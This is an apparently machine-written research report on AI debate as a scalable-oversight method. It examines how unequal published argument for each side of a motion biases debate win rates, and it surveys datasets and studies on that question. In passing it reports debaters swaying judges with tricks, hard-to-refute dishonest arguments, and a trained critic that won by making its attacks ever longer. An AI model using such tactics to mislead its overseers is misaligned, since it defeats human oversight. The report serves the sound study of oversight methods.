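# How uneven published argument for the two sides of a motion biases AI debate win rates

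## Debate as a test of honesty, and the reasons a side can win

In AI debate, a method of supervising artificial intelligence, two language models (programs that learn to write from very large amounts of text) argue opposite sides of a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Debate is one response to the problem of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Developers commonly train chatbots on human feedback, by having people rate answers and adjusting the model to produce answers that earn high ratings. Once the raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely sounds correct, this training rewards answers for sounding correct.

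Researchers test debate by running it on questions whose answers they already know and counting how often the side with the right answer wins. A high win rate suggests that honesty helps a debater win, but a side can also win because its debater has more arguments to draw on. Language models learn to argue from what people have written, and people have written far more in defence of some positions than of their opposites. In this report, coverage means the amount, variety and quality of argument for one side in the text that a model learned from or can search. No published study appears to have measured coverage on both sides of a set of debate questions and compared it with who won, so for now the size of the problem can only be estimated from indirect evidence and arithmetic.

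### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal rests on the premise that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to think of passports, because the debater who gained from the point had a reason to raise it. The exchange follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and if both debaters play well, that path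 is evidence about the whole tree.

Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes. Working alone, a judge who can run only fast (polynomial-time) checks can solve the problems in the class called P. Given an answer and its supporting evidence, the same judge can confirm solutions to problems in the larger class NP. With two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore always find the best available argument. A language model often can't, and it may have more trouble finding arguments for one side than for the other.

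The premise has other weak points. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a major obstacle for the theory, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater can easily produce a dishonest argument that the opponent has no efficient way to refute. Irving and colleagues themselves worried about a judge who already believes a debater's false opening statement, and they treated the premise as something to test separately in each setting.

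### One debate, from motion to verdict

A debate starts with a motion, which is a proposition or a question with two candidate answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, kept the correct answer and a tempting wrong one for each, and randomly assigned each debater an answer to defend. The honest debater is the one assigned the correct answer, even if that debater would have chosen the other answer when asked directly. In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, because testing whether dishonest debaters lose requires someone to defend the wrong answer.

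In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, only the debaters had read the story. Both wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation from the story. The judge gave each answer a probability before the debate began, revised the probabilities as it went on, and decided when to stop. The final probabilities were the verdict. The judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability placed on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stopped at once with 50% would score −1, and one who reached 90% after two extra rounds would score about −0.25.

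Debates between models tend to have a simpler format. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds in which both debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each, and then a judge chose an answer. Debate is also used to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to act as a critic that always argues against the solver's answer.

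Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison with debate. A single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. They designed it as a worst case of training on human feedback, to show what the opponent adds.

### The honest win rate and the baseline

The honest win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the honest debater. When the judge must choose between two answers, it equals the judge's accuracy after the debate. To find how much the debate contributed to that accuracy, an experimenter must also measure the accuracy of a comparable judge who sees the question and answers but no debate, and subtract it from the honest win rate.

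Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which handwritten digit a hidden image showed. Each program named a digit, and then the two took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to a judge, which was a small image classifier. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were chosen at random, while the honest player won 88.9% of the debates.

Unless a judge's accuracy is also measured before the debate, a failure can look like a success. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, chose the correct statement 85% of the time before debate and 79% afterward, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The human judges reached only 57.6% after debate, but they had started at 41.3%.

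Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge in a no-debate baseline may simply have seen less information, and that beating the consultancy baseline shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They prefer to measure what a debater gains by arguing for the truth. This gain is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer when an agent argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer when the agent argues for that. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the gain is about 0.29. This is a better way to compare debate with other methods, but if the true side also has better coverage, the figure includes any advantage from coverage as well as from truth.

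### Three kinds of motion

Some motions are factual questions with a known answer, such as examination questions in science or mathematics. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call these closed tasks, because the debaters get no source and must rely on what they learned in training. How much has been published for each side can therefore matter a good deal. Most of the writing on a settled scientific question probably favours the truth, but this may not hold for a popular misconception.

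Other motions concern a supplied text. In a hidden-text task, as with the science-fiction stories, the debaters can read a passage that the judge cannot. Both sides argue from the same few thousand words, so other published writing matters much less. The judge also starts with little information about which side is right. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55%.

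The third kind is the contested motion of policy or value, which has no agreed answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on moral dilemmas and disputed opinions, drawn from a pool that included whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. Researchers can't calculate an honest win rate for such motions because they can't label either side as correct. Suppose the side favouring a carbon tax wins 70% of its debates. It may be right, but it may also have the larger literature or a judge who already leaned that way, and there is no answer key to separate these explanations. On a factual motion, repeated wins by the false side would at least lower the measured honest win rate, whereas on a contested motion they would make that side look like the better one.

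One way around this is to define honesty by the model's own position. Carro and colleagues asked their models each question five times, and again in other words, and dropped every scenario on which any model changed its position under rewording, which left 145 of 300. A model's position before any debate is its model prior, and in these experiments models were more persuasive when they argued for it than against it. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the 2018 premise, but the support is weaker than it looks. A model's prior and its arguments presumably come from much the same text, so a model may argue well for its own view because that text covers it better.

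Doubts about using debate on contested questions date back to 2018, the year debate was proposed, when *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* asked whether debate's premise holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check. In a more recent talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker argues that overseers could plausibly agree on standards for truthfulness, but that people differ in what they value, and that nobody knows how to provide a training signal for value-laden questions.

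### Reasons a side can win

A side can win because its answer is true, which is the reason the experiment is meant to detect. A correct answer fits the other facts, so its defender has fewer awkward questions to dodge. This helps only if the debater can recognise the truth and the judge checks what the debaters say. On code and logic problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a critic improved the verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's points as claims to verify.

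Debater skill is the most obvious rival explanation for a win. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 won over 70% of its simultaneous debates against three other models, with each model arguing both sides. Skill includes the use of tricks, which Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in which one side sometimes used jargon, fallacies, padding or a strong early framing. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the trick, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study included only tricks that had already swayed at least one model judge, so the figure applies to tricks selected because they worked. Kenton and colleagues saw a cruder trick in training, where, without a word limit, the critic's attacks grew longer until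 it won on almost every problem.

Coverage can also help a side win. Two equally able debaters may bring unequal cases if one can recall a dozen well-developed arguments, with examples and rebuttals, while the other has to improvise.

The judge's prior can determine who wins, whatever the debaters argue. When the judge is a model, the effect of its prior is hard to separate from the effect of coverage, because the same lopsided body of text may have shaped both the judge's leaning and the debaters' arguments.

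Speaking order may matter too, though studies disagree. Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that the judge favours the second debater, who has the last word, when debaters speak in sequence. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous turns. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The order never varied within a story, so any effect of order cannot be separated from differences between the stories.

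The last reason a side can win is the burden of proof, the rule, stated or not, about who wins when neither side has settled the matter. Formal protocols make this rule explicit. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses one in which one debater makes a series of claims and the other may stop the debate to dispute any of them. If the challenger never objects, the claimant wins. Judges of ordinary debates may apply the opposite rule without saying so, and expect whoever proposes a change to prove the case for it.

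### What a side swap cancels

A side swap reruns a debate with the debaters' positions exchanged. In an invented example, the motion is that a certain supplement prevents colds, and writers have argued for it far more often than against it. Model X is a somewhat better debater than model Y, and truth has no effect on the judge.

Debater X argues yes against Y in 100 debates and wins 80. They then swap sides, and Y wins 60 of 100 arguing yes. X has won 80 debates and then 40, or 60% overall, which is a fair measure of X's skill because X had the well-covered side exactly half the time. Khan and colleagues swap sides for this reason, since they want to rank debaters and note that some answers are easier to defend than others. The yes side has won 80 debates and then 60, or 70% overall. This second average removes the difference in skill between X and Y but keeps the advantage of arguing yes.

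The honest debater is whoever holds the correct answer, so the honest win rate is the average win rate of the side with the correct answer. In the supplement example, the side arguing that the supplement works wins 70% of debates. The honest win rate is therefore 70% if the supplement works and 30% if it doesn't, and neither figure is a result of honesty.

Self-play, a debate between two copies of the same model, gives the same result more directly. The copies are equally skilled, so the yes side wins 70% of debates without any correction for skill. Both copies have the same arguments available, but one must defend the side with fewer of them.

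| Reason a side wins | Effect on the win rate of a side after a side swap | Effect in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Remains | Remains |
| Debater skill | Cancels | Absent |
| Coverage | Remains | Remains |
| Judge's prior | Remains | Remains |
| Speaking order | Cancels only if each side speaks first equally often | Same condition |
| Burden of proof | Remains | Remains |

Even after balancing for debater and speaking order, the assigned stance can have a large effect on who wins. In the simultaneous debates that Carro and colleagues ran in 2025, each pair of models argued both sides of every scenario and the judge read each debate in both orders, which made 24 verdicts per scenario. On average, the judge chose the same stance in 84.5% of them, whoever was defending it. If that figure is the share of the more common verdict, coin tosses would give about 58%. Carro and colleagues suspect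 that the judge's own prior played a substantial part. It may well have, but the same pattern would appear if the four debating models had learned from broadly similar text that covered one stance better. Separating the two explanations requires measuring both the judge's leaning before the debate and the material available to each side.

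## Measuring how much argument each side has

The coverage gap measures how unevenly argument is split between the two sides of a motion. In its simplest form it is (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of items that support the motion and *O* is the number that oppose it. A gap of 0 means the sides have equal numbers of items, 1 means every item supports the motion, and −1 means every item opposes it. On a factual motion, it helps to count items for the correct and incorrect answers instead, so that a positive gap always favours the honest debater.

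The formula does not account for volume. Three items against one give a gap of 0.50, and so do 3,000 against 1,000, though a debater with a single argument is much worse off than one with a thousand. Any published gap should therefore include both counts. Very small counts also produce extreme values. One supporting item and no opposing ones give a gap of 1. Adding half an item to each side first, a common statistical correction, reduces that to 0.50 but barely changes a gap based on hundreds of items. The logarithm of the ratio, ln(*S*/*O*), is an alternative that still distinguishes between motions when the simple gap is close to its limit. Ratios of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1 give gaps of 0.80 and 0.98, but logarithms of 2.2 and 4.6.

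### Documents, arguments, quality and rebuttals

The choice of what to count usually matters more than the choice of formula. Suppose the motion is that cities should make buses free, and a search finds 300 documents for it and 100 against, a gap of 0.50. Many of the 300 make the same few points. After a reader groups the restatements, there are 12 distinct arguments for free buses and 10 against, a gap of 0.09.

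Suppose raters then judge three of the supporting arguments and six of the opposing ones to be strong. Suppose also that opponents have published replies to nine of the 12 supporting arguments, while supporters have replied to only four of the 10 opposing ones. The opposing side is then ahead on both quality and rebuttals, even though it has only a third as many documents.

| Measure (invented example) | For free buses | Against | Gap |
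|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 300 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Distinct arguments | 12 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Arguments rated strong | 3 | 6 | −0.33 |
| Share of the other side's arguments already answered | 40% | 75% | −0.30 |

Documents are the easiest thing to count, because software can do it across a whole training corpus, but most of them may be repeats. Roush, Shabazz and colleagues (2024), in *OpenDebateEvidence*, gathered more than 3.5 million documents that American school and college debaters had used as evidence. They dropped incomplete entries and then removed those whose key passages were almost the same, which cut 2,634,023 documents to 692,989. Repetition still carries some information. Roush and colleagues treat the number of copies as a rough sign of quality, since debaters reuse good evidence, and a model may recall an argument more easily if it has read it many times.

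Removing near-copies still leaves arguments that make the same point in different words, and software has not been good at matching them. For *PAKT*, Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2024) asked annotators which of two arguments, if either, was more similar to a third. An automatic similarity measure agreed with them 42% of the time. Current language models can probably do better, but an experimenter should still check a sample by hand. The count also depends on how finely the arguments are split. "Free buses help the poor" and "free buses help poor children reach school" could be one argument or two, so both sides need the same rule. *Webis-Argument-Framing-19*, by Ajjour, Alshomary and colleagues, provides 12,326 already grouped arguments from the debate site Debatepedia for testing methods that group arguments by the aspect of the topic they address.

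Counting distinct arguments gives a decisive objection the same weight as a feeble one, so quality needs a separate measure. *Webis-ArgQuality-20* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) uses about 42,000 comparisons between pairs of arguments to score 1,271 arguments on 20 topics for logic, rhetoric, contribution to the discussion and overall quality. The dataset also records each argument's stance, so a user can compare the two sides. *UKP Convincing Arguments v1* contains 16,081 pairs of arguments, but each of its 32 files covers one side of one debate, so its rankings compare arguments only within a side and cannot show which side has the more convincing ones.

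Ready-made rebuttals are the hardest to count, because someone has to match each argument with its replies. Roush and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They had a language model annotate 85,600 pieces of debate evidence in 25 fields, including overall quality, which side the evidence benefits and how well it resists counter-arguments. They warn that they have not validated these annotations against expert raters at scale. The resistance rating is also a guess at how well an argument would withstand rebuttal, and it doesn't show whether anyone has written a rebuttal that a model could learn from.

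### Public collections of argument

On the debating site Kialo, users attach short arguments for and against a thesis, and then for and against one another's arguments. In *AI in the Gray*, Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues (2023) collected about 2,900 popular discussions, with a mean of 131 arguments each and a median of 52. In the vast majority, supporting arguments made up 40% to 60% of the total, which corresponds to a gap between −0.20 and 0.20. Moderators screen out arguments already covered in the same branch, so a Kialo count is closer to a count of distinct arguments than of documents.

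Kialo labels each argument by its relation to the one it answers, so those percentages do not show how the arguments divide on the motion. An attack on an objection is labelled as an attack even though it helps the motion. For example, a discussion might have four arguments for the motion, two objections to it, and two attacks on each objection. Four of the ten arguments (40%) would be labelled as supporting, but eight would help the motion, so the gap would be 0.60 rather than −0.20. To get 0.60, an experimenter has to trace each argument back to the thesis and switch its side at every attack along the path.

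*Data Acquisition for Argument Search* (Ajjour, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2019) introduced the collection of debate-site arguments used by the argument search engine args.me. Of the 387,740 arguments in Ajjour's *args.me corpus*, 338,620 come from Debate.org, 21,197 from Debatepedia, 14,353 from Debatewise and 13,522 from IDebate.org. Debate.org's format may largely explain why arguments for and against are nearly equal in number overall. Its formal debates consisted of posts by two opposing users, and the corpus counts each post as one argument for its writer's side, even if the post made no new point.

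Debate.org also ran opinion polls, in which any number of users could answer yes or no and give their reasons. The format didn't keep the number of arguments on each side equal, so the polls are a better place to look for gaps. Plenz and colleagues published 24,646 arguments from 140 polls with at least 25 opinions each, in a form that allows counts by side and by motion. The poll on banning animal hunting had 409 arguments, 46% for a ban and 54% against, a gap of −0.08.

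The two sides had similar numbers of arguments, but the content was quite different. Plenz and colleagues used a classifier to identify the values behind each argument. It detected concern for the equal treatment and protection of people and animals in 71% of the arguments for a ban and 9% of those against. The classifier agreed only modestly with human annotators, scoring 0.40 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but error alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The site closed in June 2022, so the polls don't cover newer issues.

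OpenDebateEvidence also has counts by side. Roush and colleagues list 1,900,933 entries from affirmative debaters and 2,437,000 from negative ones, a gap of −0.12 before duplicates are removed. This gap reflects which side used the evidence, which is not quite the same as whether the evidence supports the motion. For example, a negative team may attack the other team's particular plan, or capitalism in general, without arguing against the motion itself. The labels may also contain errors. The one sample entry that Roush and colleagues print is labeled affirmative but comes from a section of notes for the first negative speech.

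Roush and colleagues publish no counts by motion. A researcher could calculate them for policy debate, which keeps one motion for a whole year, because each entry is still labeled with its season, level and format. But the motion changes every two months in Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format that makes up about a third of the collection. Roush and colleagues removed the tournament, round and timestamp fields in 2026 to protect debaters' privacy, so a researcher would now have to read the Lincoln-Douglas entries to match them to motions.

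All these collections are weighted towards familiar controversies. *Topic Ontologies for Arguments* (Ajjour, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 45 argument corpora and found that they mostly cover topics common in public online forums, and that their creators rarely explain how they chose the topics. An experimenter will find plenty of arguments to count for motions on abortion or gun control, but probably none for physics examination questions.

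### Political stance in training data

A debate site shows what people have argued, but a model's training data may contain far more text from one side than from the other. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined training data directly. They chose three open models whose training data do not overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. Each was pre-trained on a large corpus, which for OLMo 3 and Falcon2 was mostly web pages. OLMo 3 was then post-trained on much smaller sets of example conversations and preferred answers, which shape how a model responds to users.

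Ceron and colleagues drew a random sample of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, OLMo 3's main corpus. They took 200,000 from each of the other datasets except the preferred answers, which they processed in full. They left out collections of code and mathematics and discarded non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The researchers used Gemma's label when one model labelled a document left-leaning and the other right-leaning, and the non-neutral label when only one model labelled it neutral.

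Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The last column of the table shows each ratio as a coverage gap, with left-leaning documents as *S* and right-leaning ones as *O*.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, later pre-training) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.25 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, main pre-training) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.28 |
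| RefinedWeb (Falcon2, pre-training) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.39 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pre-training) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.44 |
| Preferred answers (OLMo 3, post-training) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.63 |
| Example conversations (OLMo 3, post-training) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.73 |

The true ratios may be somewhat higher. In a test on news articles graded by human annotators, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and tended to label the rest neutral. Ceron and colleagues also ran a check that did not use a classifier to determine leaning. They compared documents from left- and right-leaning news outlets in three of the corpora and found that left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of them. However, 74 of the 94 outlets on their list counted as left-leaning, which weakens this support.

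For measuring a coverage gap, a document's stance on a particular issue is more useful than its general leaning. Ceron and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies. They scored each policy with the same formula as the coverage gap, (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*). Even people disagree about stance. Two annotators who labelled 200 documents reached an average agreement of 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed least on budget cuts and most on environmental protection.

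The counts for the Pile are below, with gaps calculated from them. The gaps for RefinedWeb are all within 0.06 of these.

| Policy | Supporting documents | Opposing documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,061 | 313 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,697 | 887 | 0.51 |
| Expanded social welfare | 971 | 447 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 792 | 559 | 0.17 |
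| Restrictive migration policy | 459 | 533 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | 1,140 | 1,568 | −0.16 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 611 | 1,680 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | 378 | 1,046 | −0.47 |

These are probably the closest published figures to a measure of each motion's coverage gap. They range from near balance on migration to more than three supporting documents for every opposing one on the environment. An experimenter who assumed the same leftward gap for every political motion would be wrong about several of them.

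Ceron and colleagues then measured the models' own stances, using 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They tested six versions of each statement, including a negation and one with the meaning reversed, under 12 instructions. They sampled 30 answers for each combination, or 2,160 per statement. The score runs from −1 (consistent opposition to a policy) to 1 (consistent support).

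Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the correlation between their stances averaged 0.88. It ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for the versions of OLMo 3 and was 0.88 for Falcon2. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.93), which Ceron and colleagues attribute to Pythia's many unusable answers. Each correlation is based on only eight policies, so even the significant ones are imprecise. The interval for Falcon2, for example, is 0.46 to 0.98.

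Ceron and colleagues describe these correlations as "associative rather than causal". They did not change the data to see whether the model would change. The corpora are also so similar that the correlations can't show that a model's stances came from its own training data. The Pile and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.997 across the eight policies, so Falcon2's stances would match the Pile, which it did not train on, about as well as they match RefinedWeb.

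Even a perfect count of stances would only approximate how much argument each side has. A document can make its stance plain without giving reasons, as a campaign slogan or a sarcastic aside does. An attack on free markets may set out the case for them at length before replying, and a model can learn that case from the attack. The classifier's instructions call for a neutral label when a document balances conflicting positions, so an article that lays out the best arguments on both sides adds nothing to either count, though it may teach a model more about how to debate the question than many partisan posts would. The categories are also so broad that a document in favour of environmental protection may contain no argument about a carbon tax, or may oppose one on the grounds that regulation is better.

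### Searching open training data for one motion

An experimenter who needs figures for a particular motion can search an open training corpus for it. Infini-gram, a text search tool, keeps an index of every position in a corpus, sorted by the words that follow. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the tool can count a phrase of any length among trillions of words almost instantly. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models, uses the same kind of index to find long passages in a model's response that also occur word for word in the training data. It then displays the documents that contain them.

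An experimenter could use the first tool to count phrases typical of each side of the free-bus motion, and the second to check whether one side's speeches repeat more existing text. But both tools find only exact wording. "Free buses mostly attract people who would have walked" and "abolishing fares empties the pavements, not the roads" make the same argument in different words, so a search for one will miss the other. This error may be larger for one side. If supporters repeat a slogan while opponents each write in their own words, exact search will exaggerate the supporters' lead. It will also count pages that quote the slogan to mock it.

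It is safer to use exact search only to collect candidates. The experimenter would search for a term that both sides use, such as "fare-free transit", take a random sample of the matching documents, classify their stances, and extract and group their arguments. Xu and colleagues (2025), whose work Ceron and colleagues describe, did the first part of this. They searched open training data for terms connected with 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and found that models' stances on these issues correlated strongly with those in the data.

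### Models with undisclosed training data

The developers of the strongest models do not publish their training data, so anyone who runs debates with those models has to estimate each side's coverage indirectly. Open corpora are a reasonable guide to which side has more, but a poorer guide to the size of the gap. The four pre-training corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied leaned the same way on every policy, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.96, although different teams had built and filtered them. On foreign policy and economic policy, however, the Pile and RefinedWeb differed significantly from the two OLMo corpora. No study appears to have tested whether the agreement holds for narrow motions, where a few hundred documents could change which side has more.

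Search results are another substitute, and when debaters can search during a debate, they directly measure what the debaters will find. But search adds its own bias to any already in the underlying text. *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Spina and colleagues, 2021) examined 21 sets of results that competitors submitted to Touché, an argument search contest. Their systems searched the args.me corpus for arguments on 49 topics. The results typically favoured one side, and the systems with the most relevant results were not necessarily the most balanced. Even a collection with similar numbers of arguments on both sides can therefore give a debater a first page of results that favours one side.

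The order of the arguments matters as well as their number, because a reader usually starts at the top. One measure that Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues tested takes the first result, then the first two, and so on up to the first five. At each step it compares the less common side's share of those results with its share of all relevant arguments, and it gives the early steps more weight. For example, if the relevant arguments divide equally and the first five results are three for the motion and two against, the gap between the two sides' shares of those results is 0.20 in any order. Before scaling, though, the measure is 1.21 if the three come first and 0.62 if the two sides alternate.

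This kind of measure treats results as balanced when they match the pool of relevant arguments, so a lopsided pool gives a lopsided target. Using a related measure, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues found that when four fifths of the relevant arguments favoured one side, five results all from that side scored only 0.15 for unfairness on a scale from 0 to 1, while five from the other side scored 1. For a debate experiment, the simple gap between the two sides in the first few results is also useful, since a debater who finds nothing for an assigned side is at a disadvantage whatever the pool looks like. A slanted query such as "free buses waste money" will tend to return pages that agree with it, so the experimenter should use neutral queries or pair each slanted query with its opposite.

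The last substitute is the model's own prior, but asking a model once whether it agrees with the motion may reveal little. Ghafouri and colleagues put the 62 statements of a political questionnaire to a series of OpenAI models and found that, with one exception, newer models were increasingly likely to avoid taking a side. By 2023, ChatGPT often replied that it had no personal opinions and summarised both positions instead. Asking for a list of arguments has a similar drawback. When Ghafouri and colleagues asked for the pros and cons of a claim, the model gave equal numbers of each, which would make the coverage gap 0 on every motion. One could instead keep asking for new arguments on each side until the model only repeats itself, then compare the number of distinct arguments for each side.

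Even a carefully measured prior reflects both coverage and later training. OLMo 3 gives some idea of how the two combine because all its training stages are public. Its stances leaned the same way after pre-training as they did at the end, so post-training does not seem to have created them. But the example conversations used in post-training were significantly more one-sided than the pre-training data on five of the eight policies, and may have strengthened existing stances. With a closed model, outsiders cannot tell how much of a leaning came from the web and how much from the developer's later choices. A developer can also train a model to stay neutral on abortion without removing any of the arguments it has learned about abortion, so a neutral prior is not evidence of equal coverage.

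## Whether more material makes a debater stronger

A coverage gap can change a verdict only if the model remembers what it read in support of its assigned side, this material improves its case and its answers to the opponent, and the judge responds to the improvement. Researchers have shown the first step convincingly for facts, but there is less evidence for each successive step. Nobody appears to have tested all three steps together by varying how much argument a model reads for one side and then having it debate.

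### From text to recall

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents related to each of a large set of trivia questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open language model, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, because when the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

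People who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether removing relevant documents lowers accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web corpus, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few. The second model also had 30% less training, which probably accounts for a little of the drop.

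*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) found the same pattern in nanochat, a family of small models whose whole pre-training corpus is public. Models with around two billion parameters were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in over 50 documents as when it appeared in five or fewer. The smallest model, with 561 million parameters, got almost nothing right at any frequency. Giving the models a passage that contained the answer reduced the effect of frequency but did not eliminate it. A debater given a source may therefore still benefit from what was in its training data.

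For debates, the most relevant update concerns citations. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than 50. An automated checker then scored how accurate the references were. For 16 models of known size, this formula explained 60% of the variation in accuracy:

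quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the model's number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Because the formula uses logarithms, even a large lead in published material brings only a modest gain. In a straight-line version of the fit, each tenfold increase in published works brings a gain of about 0.08. If the same slope held between the two sides of one motion, which is untested, a side with three times as much material as the other (a coverage gap of 0.50) would gain only about 0.04.

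The curve is also steepest in the middle, so extra material helps most when a model gets about half its references right, and helps little when it gets nearly all or nearly none right. The same coverage gap could therefore affect weak and strong debaters quite differently. Recall probably limits the strongest current models mainly on obscure motions, or on motions where one side has almost no literature.

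### From facts to arguments

None of these studies counted arguments, which are harder to match to documents than a name or a date. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Argument Collapse*. They compared 1,039 short essays that people wrote for the New York Times series Room for Debate with essays by five models from different developers on the same 195 questions. An essay's main argument counted as unique if no other essay in its group made substantially the same point about that question. Of the people's main arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

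The models also relied on the same supporting points. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often named a specific case, such as the flooding from Hurricane Sandy, while models tended to write that "research indicates" something.

Asking for variety helped somewhat. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write essays that differed as much as possible, a typical model produced about half of the distinct main arguments people had made. The five models together produced 73.9% of those arguments. They produced 98.1% of the arguments several people had made, but only 67.8% of those a single person had made.

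One would expect this if models recall common arguments more easily than rare ones. But common arguments may also be easier to think of without having read them, and Kim and colleagues did not count how often each argument appeared in training data. They did check whether the models were repeating memorized essays. In six recent forums from another magazine, some too new for three of the models to have trained on, 84.0% of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. So the models could converge without having read the essays, though their training data could have contained the same arguments from other sources.

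If models keep returning to a few common arguments, extra coverage may not give a debater many more arguments to use. A debate also has little room for more. In the format that Khan and colleagues used, each debater writes at most 450 words, enough for perhaps three or four developed arguments. A side with 30 arguments in its literature may have no advantage over a side with 10 if the model can recall a few good ones for each. The difference should matter more when one side has fewer good arguments than the debate has room for, or when only one side has specific evidence and ready-made replies.

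### Memorized answers and memorized arguments

One experiment seems to count against the whole chain of reasoning. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) turned 50 difficult exam questions into debates. One debater defended the official answer, and the other had to propose and defend a different one. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same questions. Its accuracy on them rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its debates against the original version.

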